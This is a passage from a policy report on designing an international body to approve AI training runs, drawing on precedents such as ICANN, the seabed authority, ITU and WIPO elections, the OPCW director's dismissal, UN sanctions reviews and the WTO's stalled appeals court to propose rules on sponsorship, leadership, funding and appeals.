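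Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

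### A technical body that refused

In late February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru. Within days ICANN declined, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. RIPE NCC, which allocates IP addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also refused to withdraw Russian addresses. It obeys EU sanctions by stopping listed organisations from acquiring or transferring addresses, but lets them keep using the ones they have.

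ICANN and RIPE NCC had narrow tasks and published procedures. Their refusals also fit Farrell and Newman's account, since no government had a ready way to order Russia off the internet. Both bodies also had an interest in refusing, because other countries might have built separate address systems if they thought either body could disconnect them during a war.

### Why reviews change purpose

Vague wording lets officials use a rule for new purposes. Hegseth could apply a supply chain law to a contract dispute because the word "manipulate" can cover a company's honest restrictions on its own product. Ugandan officials could use the word "terrorism" against election observers.

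New uses are also tempting because an institution that already has staff, files and the power to refuse can use that power for another purpose with little extra effort. SWIFT didn't need new equipment to disconnect Iran, and China's testers only had to add questions.

People who refuse access often lose nothing by it, and they are more careful when they do have something to lose. The EU spared Gazprombank because EU members needed gas, and ICANN, which declined to disconnect Russia, could have damaged its own network by doing so. An approval body would lose almost nothing by refusing a compute job, and its members might benefit because more chips would be left for them. Charging wrongful refusals to the body's budget would give it something to lose, as long as someone else decided which refusals were wrongful.

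### Testing the remedies

A closed list of grounds for refusal would prevent some abuse. The two rulings on Anthropic come close to a test of this, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law but reached a different result under the broader wording of the newer one. A treaty should therefore define each ground by a specific danger from the computation, such as help with making a biological weapon. Reviewers will sometimes find an unlisted danger, so they could have the power to stop such a job for 30 days while members vote on adding a new ground.

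Expiry dates force governments to reconsider a sanction. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia have needed unanimous renewal every six months, and in January 2025 Hungary held out until it got assurances about energy supplies. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would make this kind of bargaining harder. Access agreements can expire too, and CERN could end Russian access just by letting one lapse, without finding that any scientist had done something wrong. A compute pool should let exclusions expire unless members renew them, but continue access unless members vote to end it.

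A separate body could decide on sanctions so that safety reviewers never had to. SWIFT already works roughly this way, since it disconnects the banks that the law requires it to and doesn't choose them itself. This keeps technical staff out of the politics, but it didn't prevent governments from using SWIFT against other countries. A separate body would at least let applicants know whether they were refused because of their workload or their country. If that body were the UN Security Council, however, its five permanent members could veto sanctions against themselves and their allies.

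Humanitarian exemptions are easier to write than to make work. The Security Council exempted aid from its asset freezes in December 2022, but an exemption can still fail if banks are too frightened to use it, as Iran's medicine shortages show. A compute pool could avoid this by running the protected jobs itself. After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries agreed to hold emergency oil reserves, and Just Security calls for similar agreements to guarantee access to AI. The pool could reserve some inference capacity for hospitals and emergency services in excluded countries. It would have to limit these users to approved models, since even 16 H100s could run hundreds of agents for some other purpose.

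## Records of international bodies: state sponsorship of applicants and contests for leadership

Several international bodies accept applications only through governments, so a government can stop a project by not submitting it, even if the body lists fair grounds for refusal. Governments also choose the people who run these bodies and have occasionally removed a leader they disliked.

### How a company applies to explore the deep seabed

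The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. By 2025 it had issued 31 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members hadn't agreed on the rules.

To apply, a company needs a sponsoring state, which must be a member of the Authority and promise to make the company follow the rules. The company must be a national of that state or under its effective control. If another member state or its nationals control the company, the treaty requires that state to sponsor it too. In practice, the Authority has usually treated registration and regulation in the sponsoring state as effective control, so the parent company's government doesn't have to agree.

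The company then pays a $500,000 fee and submits a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission checks the company's finances, expertise and environmental plans, mostly in closed meetings. States nominate the commission's experts, and the Authority's Council elects them. If the commission recommends the plan, it is approved unless the Council rejects it, normally within 60 days.

Rejecting a recommended plan takes two thirds of the Council members voting, including a majority in each of four chambers. Three of those chambers have only four states each: one for the largest consumers of the minerals, one for the largest investors in seabed mining and one for the largest exporters. If all 36 members vote, two states in one of these small chambers can block a rejection that the other 34 support.

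This rule is close to the opposite of a veto, and it would suit the hospitals with the tumour model very well. If, as assumed earlier, each member independently objects to a fifth of harmless jobs, practically every harmless job would pass. But if each member noticed the danger in 60% of dangerous jobs, the Council would stop fewer than one in ten of those the experts had wrongly recommended. The system's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the expert commission. An approval body could use the seabed rule for ordinary jobs, but it would need a Council that can overrule its experts more easily for potentially catastrophic ones.

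If the commission doesn't recommend a plan, the Council can still approve it, but only by a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. The experts' recommendation therefore matters far more than most members' votes.

### Small sponsors and foreign companies

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which is based in Canada, and Tonga sponsors another. When a company from a rich country applies for an exploration area, it generally has to identify two areas of similar value, and the Authority reserves one for developing countries or for its own future mining arm. Foreign companies have a reason to seek sponsors like Nauru and Tonga because a subsidiary sponsored by a developing country can explore the reserved areas.

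The arrangement gives Nauru income it could hardly earn from the seabed by itself. It also gave this small sponsor a lot of influence. In June 2021 its government set the timetable for nearly 170 members by invoking a treaty clause that required the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. The Council missed the deadline.

A sponsor this small may struggle to supervise a large mining company, or may be reluctant to risk losing it. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duty of supervision. It warned that if their duties differed, companies might register wherever the rules were weakest.

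The Metals Company then turned to the United States, which has never joined the seabed treaty and has a 1980 law that lets its government license seabed mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and within days the company's American subsidiary applied to mine commercially. That July, the Authority's Council asked its expert commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations.

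A compute pool would be harder to leave because it controls the chips, unless the state offering the alternative hosts most of them. An American developer that disliked an approval body's decision would have good reason to ask its own government for a national licence instead.

### Satellites and the governments that file for them

Companies that want to operate satellites also need a government to file for them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the world register of satellite frequencies and orbits. A national regulator files the company's plan, the ITU publishes it, and the regulator negotiates with other regulators whose earlier-filed systems might suffer interference. The ITU then records the frequencies, which gives them international protection. Earlier filings generally have priority, so a company can lose its place in the queue if its government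 takes six months to forward the application.

Governments can file for applicants other than their own large companies. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions, far more than it needed, in order to rent them out. After objections from Intelsat and others, it kept about six. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites on behalf of E-Space, a start-up with an American founder. An applicant mainly needs a willing government, because the ITU focuses more on whether a plan fits the rules than on whether it is wise.

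A third country can help applicants whose own government can't file. Taiwan isn't an ITU member and can't file for itself, but its largest telephone company has shared satellites with Singapore's, using an orbital position that Singapore registered.

A home government can still act against a company that goes abroad after being refused. In December 2017 the American regulator refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four satellites, which it considered too small for others to track reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month and later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The regulator had a real safety reason for its refusal, which shows that governments are sometimes right to stop an application at the national stage.

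### When a government won't forward the application

Suppose a laboratory wants to use pooled chips to train a model that detects internet censorship, and its own government is the main censor. Or a start-up wants to compete with a company that the industry minister owns shares in. Either government could block the application without refusing it, simply by not acting on it.

Under the seabed system, each applicant could set up a subsidiary abroad and ask that country to sponsor it. Under the satellite system, it could look for a friendly regulator. The start-up might manage this if it had investors and staff who could move. The laboratory probably couldn't, especially if it belonged to a public university. If the approval body also enforced the rule that the controlling country must co-sponsor, both would still need sponsorship from their home countries.

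A loose rule on sponsorship lets a dissident laboratory get around its own government, but it also lets a reckless developer choose the least careful government as its sponsor. Either applicant has to persuade only one state out of perhaps 190.

Letting applicants apply directly would remove much of this difficulty. An inventor from a member country of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) can already file an international patent application either through the national patent office or directly with WIPO in Geneva. The United States and China still require a security check before anyone files abroad for an invention made on their territory. In the United States, an inventor who has applied for an American patent can generally file abroad after six months if the government hasn't objected.

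An approval body could copy this with a shorter deadline. It would notify the applicant's government, give it perhaps 30 days to object on stated security grounds, and treat silence as consent. This would deal well with neglect and favouritism. A government could still invent a security objection to stop a project, but it would have to put the objection in writing, so the applicant could respond to it.

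The sponsoring state's purpose is to supervise the company and answer for damage. Seabed mining needs this supervision because it takes place thousands of kilometres from any inspector. Training on pooled chips needs it less, because the body itself would monitor the job. State supervision matters more once the finished model leaves the pool, so the body could accept direct applications for training and require a responsible government only when someone wants to release or deploy the model.

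States would still take part in the decision if applicants could apply directly. Charities can apply directly for official access to the UN, but a committee of 19 governments reviews their requests. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India sent it more than 100 questions. It got access in December 2022, after the committee's parent body voted to bypass the committee. A limit on the number of rounds of questions would have helped the network more than the right to apply directly.

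It also would not make applying safe. If officials from a dissident laboratory's government worked at the body, that government would learn from the application what the laboratory was working on, even without formal notice. This problem is especially bad under the 2025 draft agreement, which requires its technical staff to give everything they learn to the American and Chinese governments.

### Electing the head of the ITU and WIPO

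States choose leaders much as they choose applicants. At the ITU, governments nominate the candidates, and a conference held every four years elects the secretary-general, a deputy and three directors. According to the ITU's explanation, the same conference elects the 48-state Council and the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the rules on frequencies and satellites.

The 2022 contest for secretary-general was between Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had run the agency's development bureau, and Rashid Ismailov, a Russian. The United States and its allies wanted companies, engineers and civil society to keep managing the internet alongside governments, while Russia and China wanted governments to have more control. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reports that industry officials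 had expected her to win, but not by so much. 6GWorld's *Doreen Bogdan-Martin Wins ITU Election to Become First Female Secretary-General* describes the result as a geopolitical win for the United States after a strong push for votes. The election came seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is hard to tell how much the vote reflected opinions about the internet rather than the war.

Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term as ITU chief in November 2026 and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The other posts were more competitive. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026) reports that the vote for deputy went to a third round. Adel Darwish of Bahrain eventually won. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the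 development bureau.

That left no African among the top five officials of an agency whose main unfinished task is to connect the quarter of humanity still offline. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won neither. Alexander, a former senior American official on internet governance, presents the results as a victory for democracies and an open internet, but an African government might describe them differently.

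WIPO's 2020 leadership contest involved concerns closer to those an AI approval body would raise. The leading candidates were Daren Tang of Singapore and Wang Binying of China, who had worked at WIPO for decades. American officials campaigned against Wang, arguing that a country they accused of stealing intellectual property shouldn't run the agency that protects it. Patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and critics feared that a Chinese head could let Beijing see them early. Chinese diplomats accused the United States of pressuring other countries. Tang won the decisive committee vote by 55 to 28.

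The head of a compute approval body would have access to plans worth far more than most patents, so similar campaigns would be likely at every election, whoever the candidates were.

### Does the leader's nationality change decisions?

Governments that win the leadership of an agency usually assume that it helps them, but there is little direct evidence of this from these agencies. Nobody has shown that the ITU treated American satellite filings better after 2022 or that WIPO would have leaked patents under Wang. While Houlin Zhao of China led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, called New IP, which critics thought would make state control easier. The members never adopted it, but the post did give Zhao a platform, and he publicly defended Huawei against American accusations.

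In *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider examined the European Union's agriculture commissioners, who controlled the EU's largest fund and had sworn to serve the whole union. A country's share of the EU budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year, while its national held the post. In 2010, Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where developing countries with a seat on the board received more than twice as much from the bank's main lending arm as those without one.

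These findings apply best to an approval body that allocates scarce computing time. One percentage point of the world's current compute is about 171,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times what a year-long run the size of GPT-6 Astra would need. The findings apply less well to safety decisions, where a leader has fewer ways to help a favoured country unnoticed, though a head who never overruled a safety reviewer could still decide which applications staff looked at first.

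### Removing a director: the chemical weapons body in 2002

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended, but less than two years later the United States asked him to leave.

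American officials accused Bustani of poor management and of taking initiatives without consulting members. He said the real reason for their opposition was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation. Inspections there could have weakened the American case for war. The organisation's finances were in a poor state, but partly because members, including the United States, were late in paying.

In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, failed in the Executive Council. It got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two thirds. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, then called a special conference of all members and warned that the organisation might not survive if he stayed. On April 22 the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

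Abstentions didn't count, so about a third of the organisation's roughly 145 members were enough to remove a director whom the members had unanimously reappointed. The treaty had no procedure for dismissing a director. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, after his successor had taken over.

Nobody can measure how Bustani's dismissal affected inspections. Iraq didn't join until 2009, but it might have stayed out even if he had remained. The dismissal more likely made later directors less willing to annoy a large contributor, which the records don't show because it consists of things they decided not to do.

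### Terms, recall and money

A leader limited to a single long term would not need to please governments to be reappointed. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. The president of the European Central Bank, by contrast, serves eight years and can't be reappointed. But members would be stuck with a mediocre leader for longer. A leader near the end of a single term may also want a job from one of the governments or AI companies, so the single term would have to come with a ban on taking such jobs for a few years afterward.

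Protection from recall would have saved Bustani, but a single term wouldn't have, because he was already in his last one. If the rules had required two thirds of all members to vote for dismissal, his opponents would have needed 97 votes instead of 48. An approval body could also require an independent panel to find serious misconduct or incapacity before a leader can be dismissed. Complete protection would be a mistake, because the body would need some way to remove a leader who took bribes or hid a dangerous run. The Director-General in the 2025 draft, whom the American and Chinese governments can recall at any time, has almost no protection.

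Legal protection is less useful to an international body if one member can stop paying. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the US government to stop its contributions, and the agency lost 22% of its budget. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, is much less vulnerable to this because around 95% of its income comes from fees, mostly for patents.

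An approval body that charged fees for computing time would depend on its few biggest customers and lose income whenever it refused one of their jobs. A flat levy on every chip in the pool, busy or idle, would avoid this. If a contributor that paid 22% of the budget stopped paying, a reserve of one year's budget could cover the gap for about four and a half years, which is longer than an American presidential term.

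### The rival AI bodies of 2026

Governments are already competing over where international decisions about AI will be made. None of the bodies they created or proposed in 2026 can approve a training run, but one of them might later house an institution that could.

On July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

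RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) explains that WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technology. This appeals to countries that fear exclusion from American chips and models. But China proposed and hosts the organisation, so it would probably have great influence over it, and members with little AI of their own would find it hard to resist that influence.

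Finland and Norway led the September call for mandatory testing and a possible new oversight body. More than 30 countries, mostly European, had signed it by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). At least one country, Kazakhstan, is in both camps. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on November 9 with a commitment to common methods for evaluating frontier models.

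Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the need for a new central institution. He prefers many national and regional institutes whose results others can compare and check, much as separate organisations manage different parts of the internet. This would leave no single leadership post worth capturing. The arrangement suits judging whether a model is dangerous better than allocating chips, because two institutes can test the same model but can't both allocate the same chips.

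The UN has the broadest membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met for two days in Geneva in July and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything specific.

A separate UN scientific panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any one country. Experts could apply through an open call without a government's nomination. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a binding treaty with a compute threshold between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which this panel would regularly review. It also calls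 for funding so that developing countries can take part. Giving the panel this job would keep any one director or pair of governments from controlling changes to the threshold, though the General Assembly would still choose the panel's members.

On September 22, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were about to ask the Security Council for international oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Seven weeks after the speech, his administration backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election at the ITU. The American government evidently still values leading an international body that already controls something American companies need. It has less reason to create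 a new one, because it can already control most of the world's AI chips through its own laws.

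## Court and tribunal decisions: appeals against international bodies

If an approval body refused the Brazilian hospitals' tumour model, the hospitals would struggle to find a court that could hear their complaint. Treaties and national laws generally protect international organisations from lawsuits in national courts, partly so that a host country can't use its judges to control them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes only between states. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals and private groups, but only against its member states.

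This immunity can hold even after terrible harm. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed around 10,000 people. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that victims couldn't sue the UN, even if it had failed to give them the alternative way to settle claims that its own treaty requires.

In 2015, Indian farmers and fishermen sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, in Washington over damage from a coal power plant that the IFC had helped to finance. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities in the United States. The farmers and fishermen still lost, because lower courts decided that their case centred on conduct in India. The founding treaty of an approval body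 could also grant it complete immunity.

Some legal scholars think international bodies should follow the same rules as government agencies. Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart called these rules "global administrative law" in a 2005 article. An applicant would get notice of any objections, a hearing to answer them, reasons for the decision and an independent review. The three scholars found such rules developing piecemeal in many organisations, but no general law that an applicant could enforce.

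### Kadi's 11 years on the list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. It gave him no reasons and no hearing. UN members had to freeze his money, and the EU did so within days.

Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets to carry out its decision. A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to review measures the Security Council had required. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It left the UN listing in place, but held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision. Kadi had never seen the evidence against him, so he couldn't defend himself. The court kept the freeze in place for three months to let the EU correct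 this.

The EU sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and froze his money again. He sued again and won in July 2013. The court required at least one reason that was specific enough and backed by evidence. One of the allegations was too vague, and the EU had no evidence for the others. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

European judges could rule on Kadi's case only because the UN relied on the EU to freeze his money. An approval body that could switch off chips remotely wouldn't need any national authority to enforce its refusals, so a national court would have much less to review.

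### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list in December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory. The office began work in July 2010, according to its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2011). Listed people apply to it directly and don't need their government's support.

The Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from governments, then two to four months in dialogue with the applicant, usually including an interview. The Ombudsperson's report goes to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, the name stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members want to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. According to the United Nations,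 the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of 2024.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) reports that 72 (69%) of the 105 cases that had gone through the whole process by March 2025 ended in removal. This shows that a review without a court can change many decisions. It doesn't show that 69% of listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases may be more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson considers whether there is a good reason for the listing now, even if there may have been one years earlier.

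The office is slow. The five latest decided cases in its reports took 12 to 14 months each, more than 40 times as long as the hospitals' nine-day training run. The office also depends on governments that don't have to help it. In two cases completed in mid-2024, seven states never replied to its requests, according to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). After almost 15 years, it had only 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information.

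Lang (2021), in *Non-Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, lists a lack of independence among the features that distinguish the office of the UN Security Council Ombudsperson from a court. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval, and a UN cash shortage forced Richard Malanjum, who then held the post, to postpone an interview with an applicant. He resigned effective October 2025. NEB's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* reports the appointment of Ngassa, a Cameroonian judge.

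The Ombudsperson covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists. People on the others must apply through a "focal point", whose mandate the Security Council strengthened in 2024 (United Nations (2024)).

### Other places to complain

The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, takes complaints from people who say a project has harmed them because the bank broke its own policies. The panel investigates and reports, but the bank's board decides what to do. The panel's first case concerned a planned dam in Nepal, and the bank withdrew from the project in 1995. Complainants can therefore win a lot without a binding order if the panel's report embarrasses the bank enough.

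Interpol circulates "red notices", which ask police around the world to find and provisionally arrest someone. Some governments have used them against political opponents. A wanted person can apply directly to an independent commission, and since 2017 Interpol has had to obey the commission's decisions. This procedure is probably the best existing model for an applicant whose own government is hostile.

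The Seabed Disputes Chamber is a court where a company refused by the International Seabed Authority can sue if it has a sponsoring state. The judges can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers, but they can't substitute their own judgement for the Authority's on matters within its discretion. If the same limit applied to appeals against a body that approves AI workloads, it would protect a reviewer's honest opinion about a workload's danger, but also a dishonest opinion if the applicant couldn't prove the dishonesty.

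The fastest model for appeals is the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which sends arbitrators to the Olympic Games to settle disputes within about 24 hours. On February 1, 2018, the court cleared 28 Russian athletes of doping offences for lack of evidence. The International Olympic Committee still refused to invite those who wanted to compete at that month's Winter Games, and on February 9 the court upheld the refusal, treating an invitation as a separate matter from a doping penalty. A laboratory seeking pooled compute could similarly win its appeal on safety and then learn that it wasn't eligible, so it should be able to challenge both decisions in one appeal.

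| Body | Who can complain | Who decides | Speed | What the decision can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | People and groups on the list | Committee of governments, after a recommendation | 12–14 months recently | Remove a name |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Groups of people a project affects | The bank's board, after a report | Often over a year | Change the project, if the board agrees |
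| Interpol's commission | Anyone with data in the files | Independent members | Nine months to rule on an admissible deletion request | Delete the data |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, contractors and sponsored applicants | Judges | No company's case decided in its first 25 years | Find a misuse of power and award damages |
| Sports court at the Olympics | Athletes, teams and sports bodies | Arbitrators | About 24 hours | Overturn an exclusion |

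### How one country stopped the WTO's appeals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had an appeal court with binding powers until the United States disabled it. Panels rule on trade disputes between governments, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear each appeal. Every appointment requires consensus, so any WTO member can block one. The United States began doing so in 2017, and by December 11, 2019, the Appellate Body had only one member left. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding second hearing since that date, as the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) records.

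A WTO panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can ignore the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On June 23 it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 98th time, against the wishes of 130 WTO members (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

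American officials have long complained that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its 90-day deadline, and they were right about the deadline. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) says the "fundamental concerns" remain. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration also kept blocking appointments to the body. The EU, China and others set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only the members that join.

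A compute appeals panel would need protection from governments that block the appointment of judges. If refusals stood whenever the panel lacked judges, a government could block appointments to keep its rivals' jobs off the chips. If refusals lapsed instead, a government could block appointments so that its own dangerous job could run. The treaty should therefore let a majority appoint judges when consensus fails, and keep outgoing judges in office until their replacements arrive.

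### A refused laboratory under the 2025 draft

Article XI of the 2025 draft agreement lets any member state raise a concern about another's compliance. The other state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to help adjudicate. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions, but the article sets no deadline for a ruling.

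The hospitals would first have to persuade Brazil to complain. If the American inspector had refused their workload, Brazil would have to accuse the United States of breaking the agreement. But the draft lets either inspector withhold approval, so a refusal probably wouldn't break any rule. Even if it did, the United States would be one of the two judges, and both judges must agree.

Winning an appeal might not get a refused job approved. The measures listed for a violation include extra monitoring, giving up hardware and sanctions. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention approving a job that an inspector wrongly refused.

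Scher and colleagues designed the procedure for a different purpose. They hope it is quick enough that a state suspecting a secret superintelligence project will wait for a ruling before attacking a data centre. They modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their article omits that route. It would have been open to Brazil but not to the hospitals, because only states can bring cases to that court.

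The hospitals would do better to change the job and apply again, which the draft does not forbid. They could also ask for an exemption for medical work, or cut the job to a fifth of its size so that it no longer needed approval.

### American courts and export decisions

If an American export control kept an approved job off the chips, American courts would offer the applicant little help. People can normally challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 2018 export control law exempts the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from that kind of review. A refused exporter has 45 days to appeal to a senior official in the same department, whose decision is final.

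Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond the law. The second claim is very hard to win. The US Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the law didn't allow listings on human rights grounds, but in 2022 an appeals court in Washington rejected its request for early relief. The judges held that the company had to show a violation of a clear and specific command and hadn't done so.

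Constitutional claims can succeed. A judge found, for example, that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. But the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so the Brazilian hospitals couldn't make the same argument. Secrecy is another obstacle. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Just Security had to infer the probable legal basis from press reports.

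### An appeal that takes six weeks

An approval body could offer a much better appeals process than any of these. A refused applicant would have two weeks to appeal directly. The body would then have one week to hand over its file, and three judges from a standing list would have three weeks to hold a hearing and decide. None of the judges could be from the applicant's country or from a country that had objected to the job.

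The caseload should be manageable. If the body received 10,000 applications a year and refused 5%, and a fifth of the refused applicants appealed, the judges would have 100 cases a year. That is nearly as many as the UN Ombudsperson accepted in 15 years, so the panel would need a proper staff and budget.

Some evidence would be secret, such as an intelligence report that an applicant is a front for a weapons programme. Britain and Canada use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who see secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who can't see it. But after seeing the evidence, they generally can't discuss it with that person, who might have an innocent explanation.

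The judges would need security clearance too, and a government could refuse it to judges it disliked. Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same people. Each government could clear several judges of different nationalities in advance, and at least one of them would sit on any case that used its secrets. If a government still refused to show the panel its evidence, the judges should ignore that evidence, as the European Court of Justice decided in Kadi's second case.

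Judges who found a refusal unjustified could order approval of an ordinary job. For the largest training runs, where a mistake could be catastrophic, they might only send the application back to different reviewers. The applicant would then lose more time, but judges who aren't AI experts wouldn't make the final decision on a dangerous model.

Whether a job may run during an appeal should depend on why the international body refused it. If the dispute is about the applicant's eligibility, the applicant could train its model while the finished parameters stayed locked inside the monitored site. If the applicant lost, the body would delete the parameters. A job would have to wait for the ruling if reviewers fear that the training itself is dangerous, for example because the model might escape.

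### Stopping a run before the hearing

The main safety objection to appeals is that they take time. If a model in training starts to show dangerous abilities, six weeks of legal argument could be far too long, and a developer with good lawyers might use all of that time.

The body can avoid this by stopping the run at once and holding the hearing afterwards. American mine inspectors who find an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the operator then has 30 days to challenge the order. The European court accepted the same principle in 2008, when it held that Kadi had no right to a warning before the freeze, because a warning would have let him move his money, but that he was entitled to the reasons soon afterwards.

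Stopping a small job first does little harm, since the hospitals could save their half-trained model and resume later. But if a run's 32,000 H100s stood idle for six weeks, it would lose about $97 million of computing time at $3 per chip-hour. A competitor's government might raise a false alarm to cause that loss. One judge should therefore check within three days that the stop rests on specific evidence about that run, and lift it if there is none.

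If the full panel then missed its six-week deadline, the body could keep the run stopped, since restarting it automatically would be reckless, and start paying the developer for the delay. The payments would give the body a reason to finish the case.

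## Disclosure records: what publishing or withholding decisions does

An appeal can correct one refusal, but the applicant usually can't tell whether the body treated a similar job from another country better. Outsiders could find out if the body published its decisions. But an application for a large training run describes the developer's code, data and plans, which its competitors would want to read. Some jobs will be military. And a full explanation of why a job is dangerous may teach readers how to do something dangerous.

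### Refusal letters at the US drug regulator

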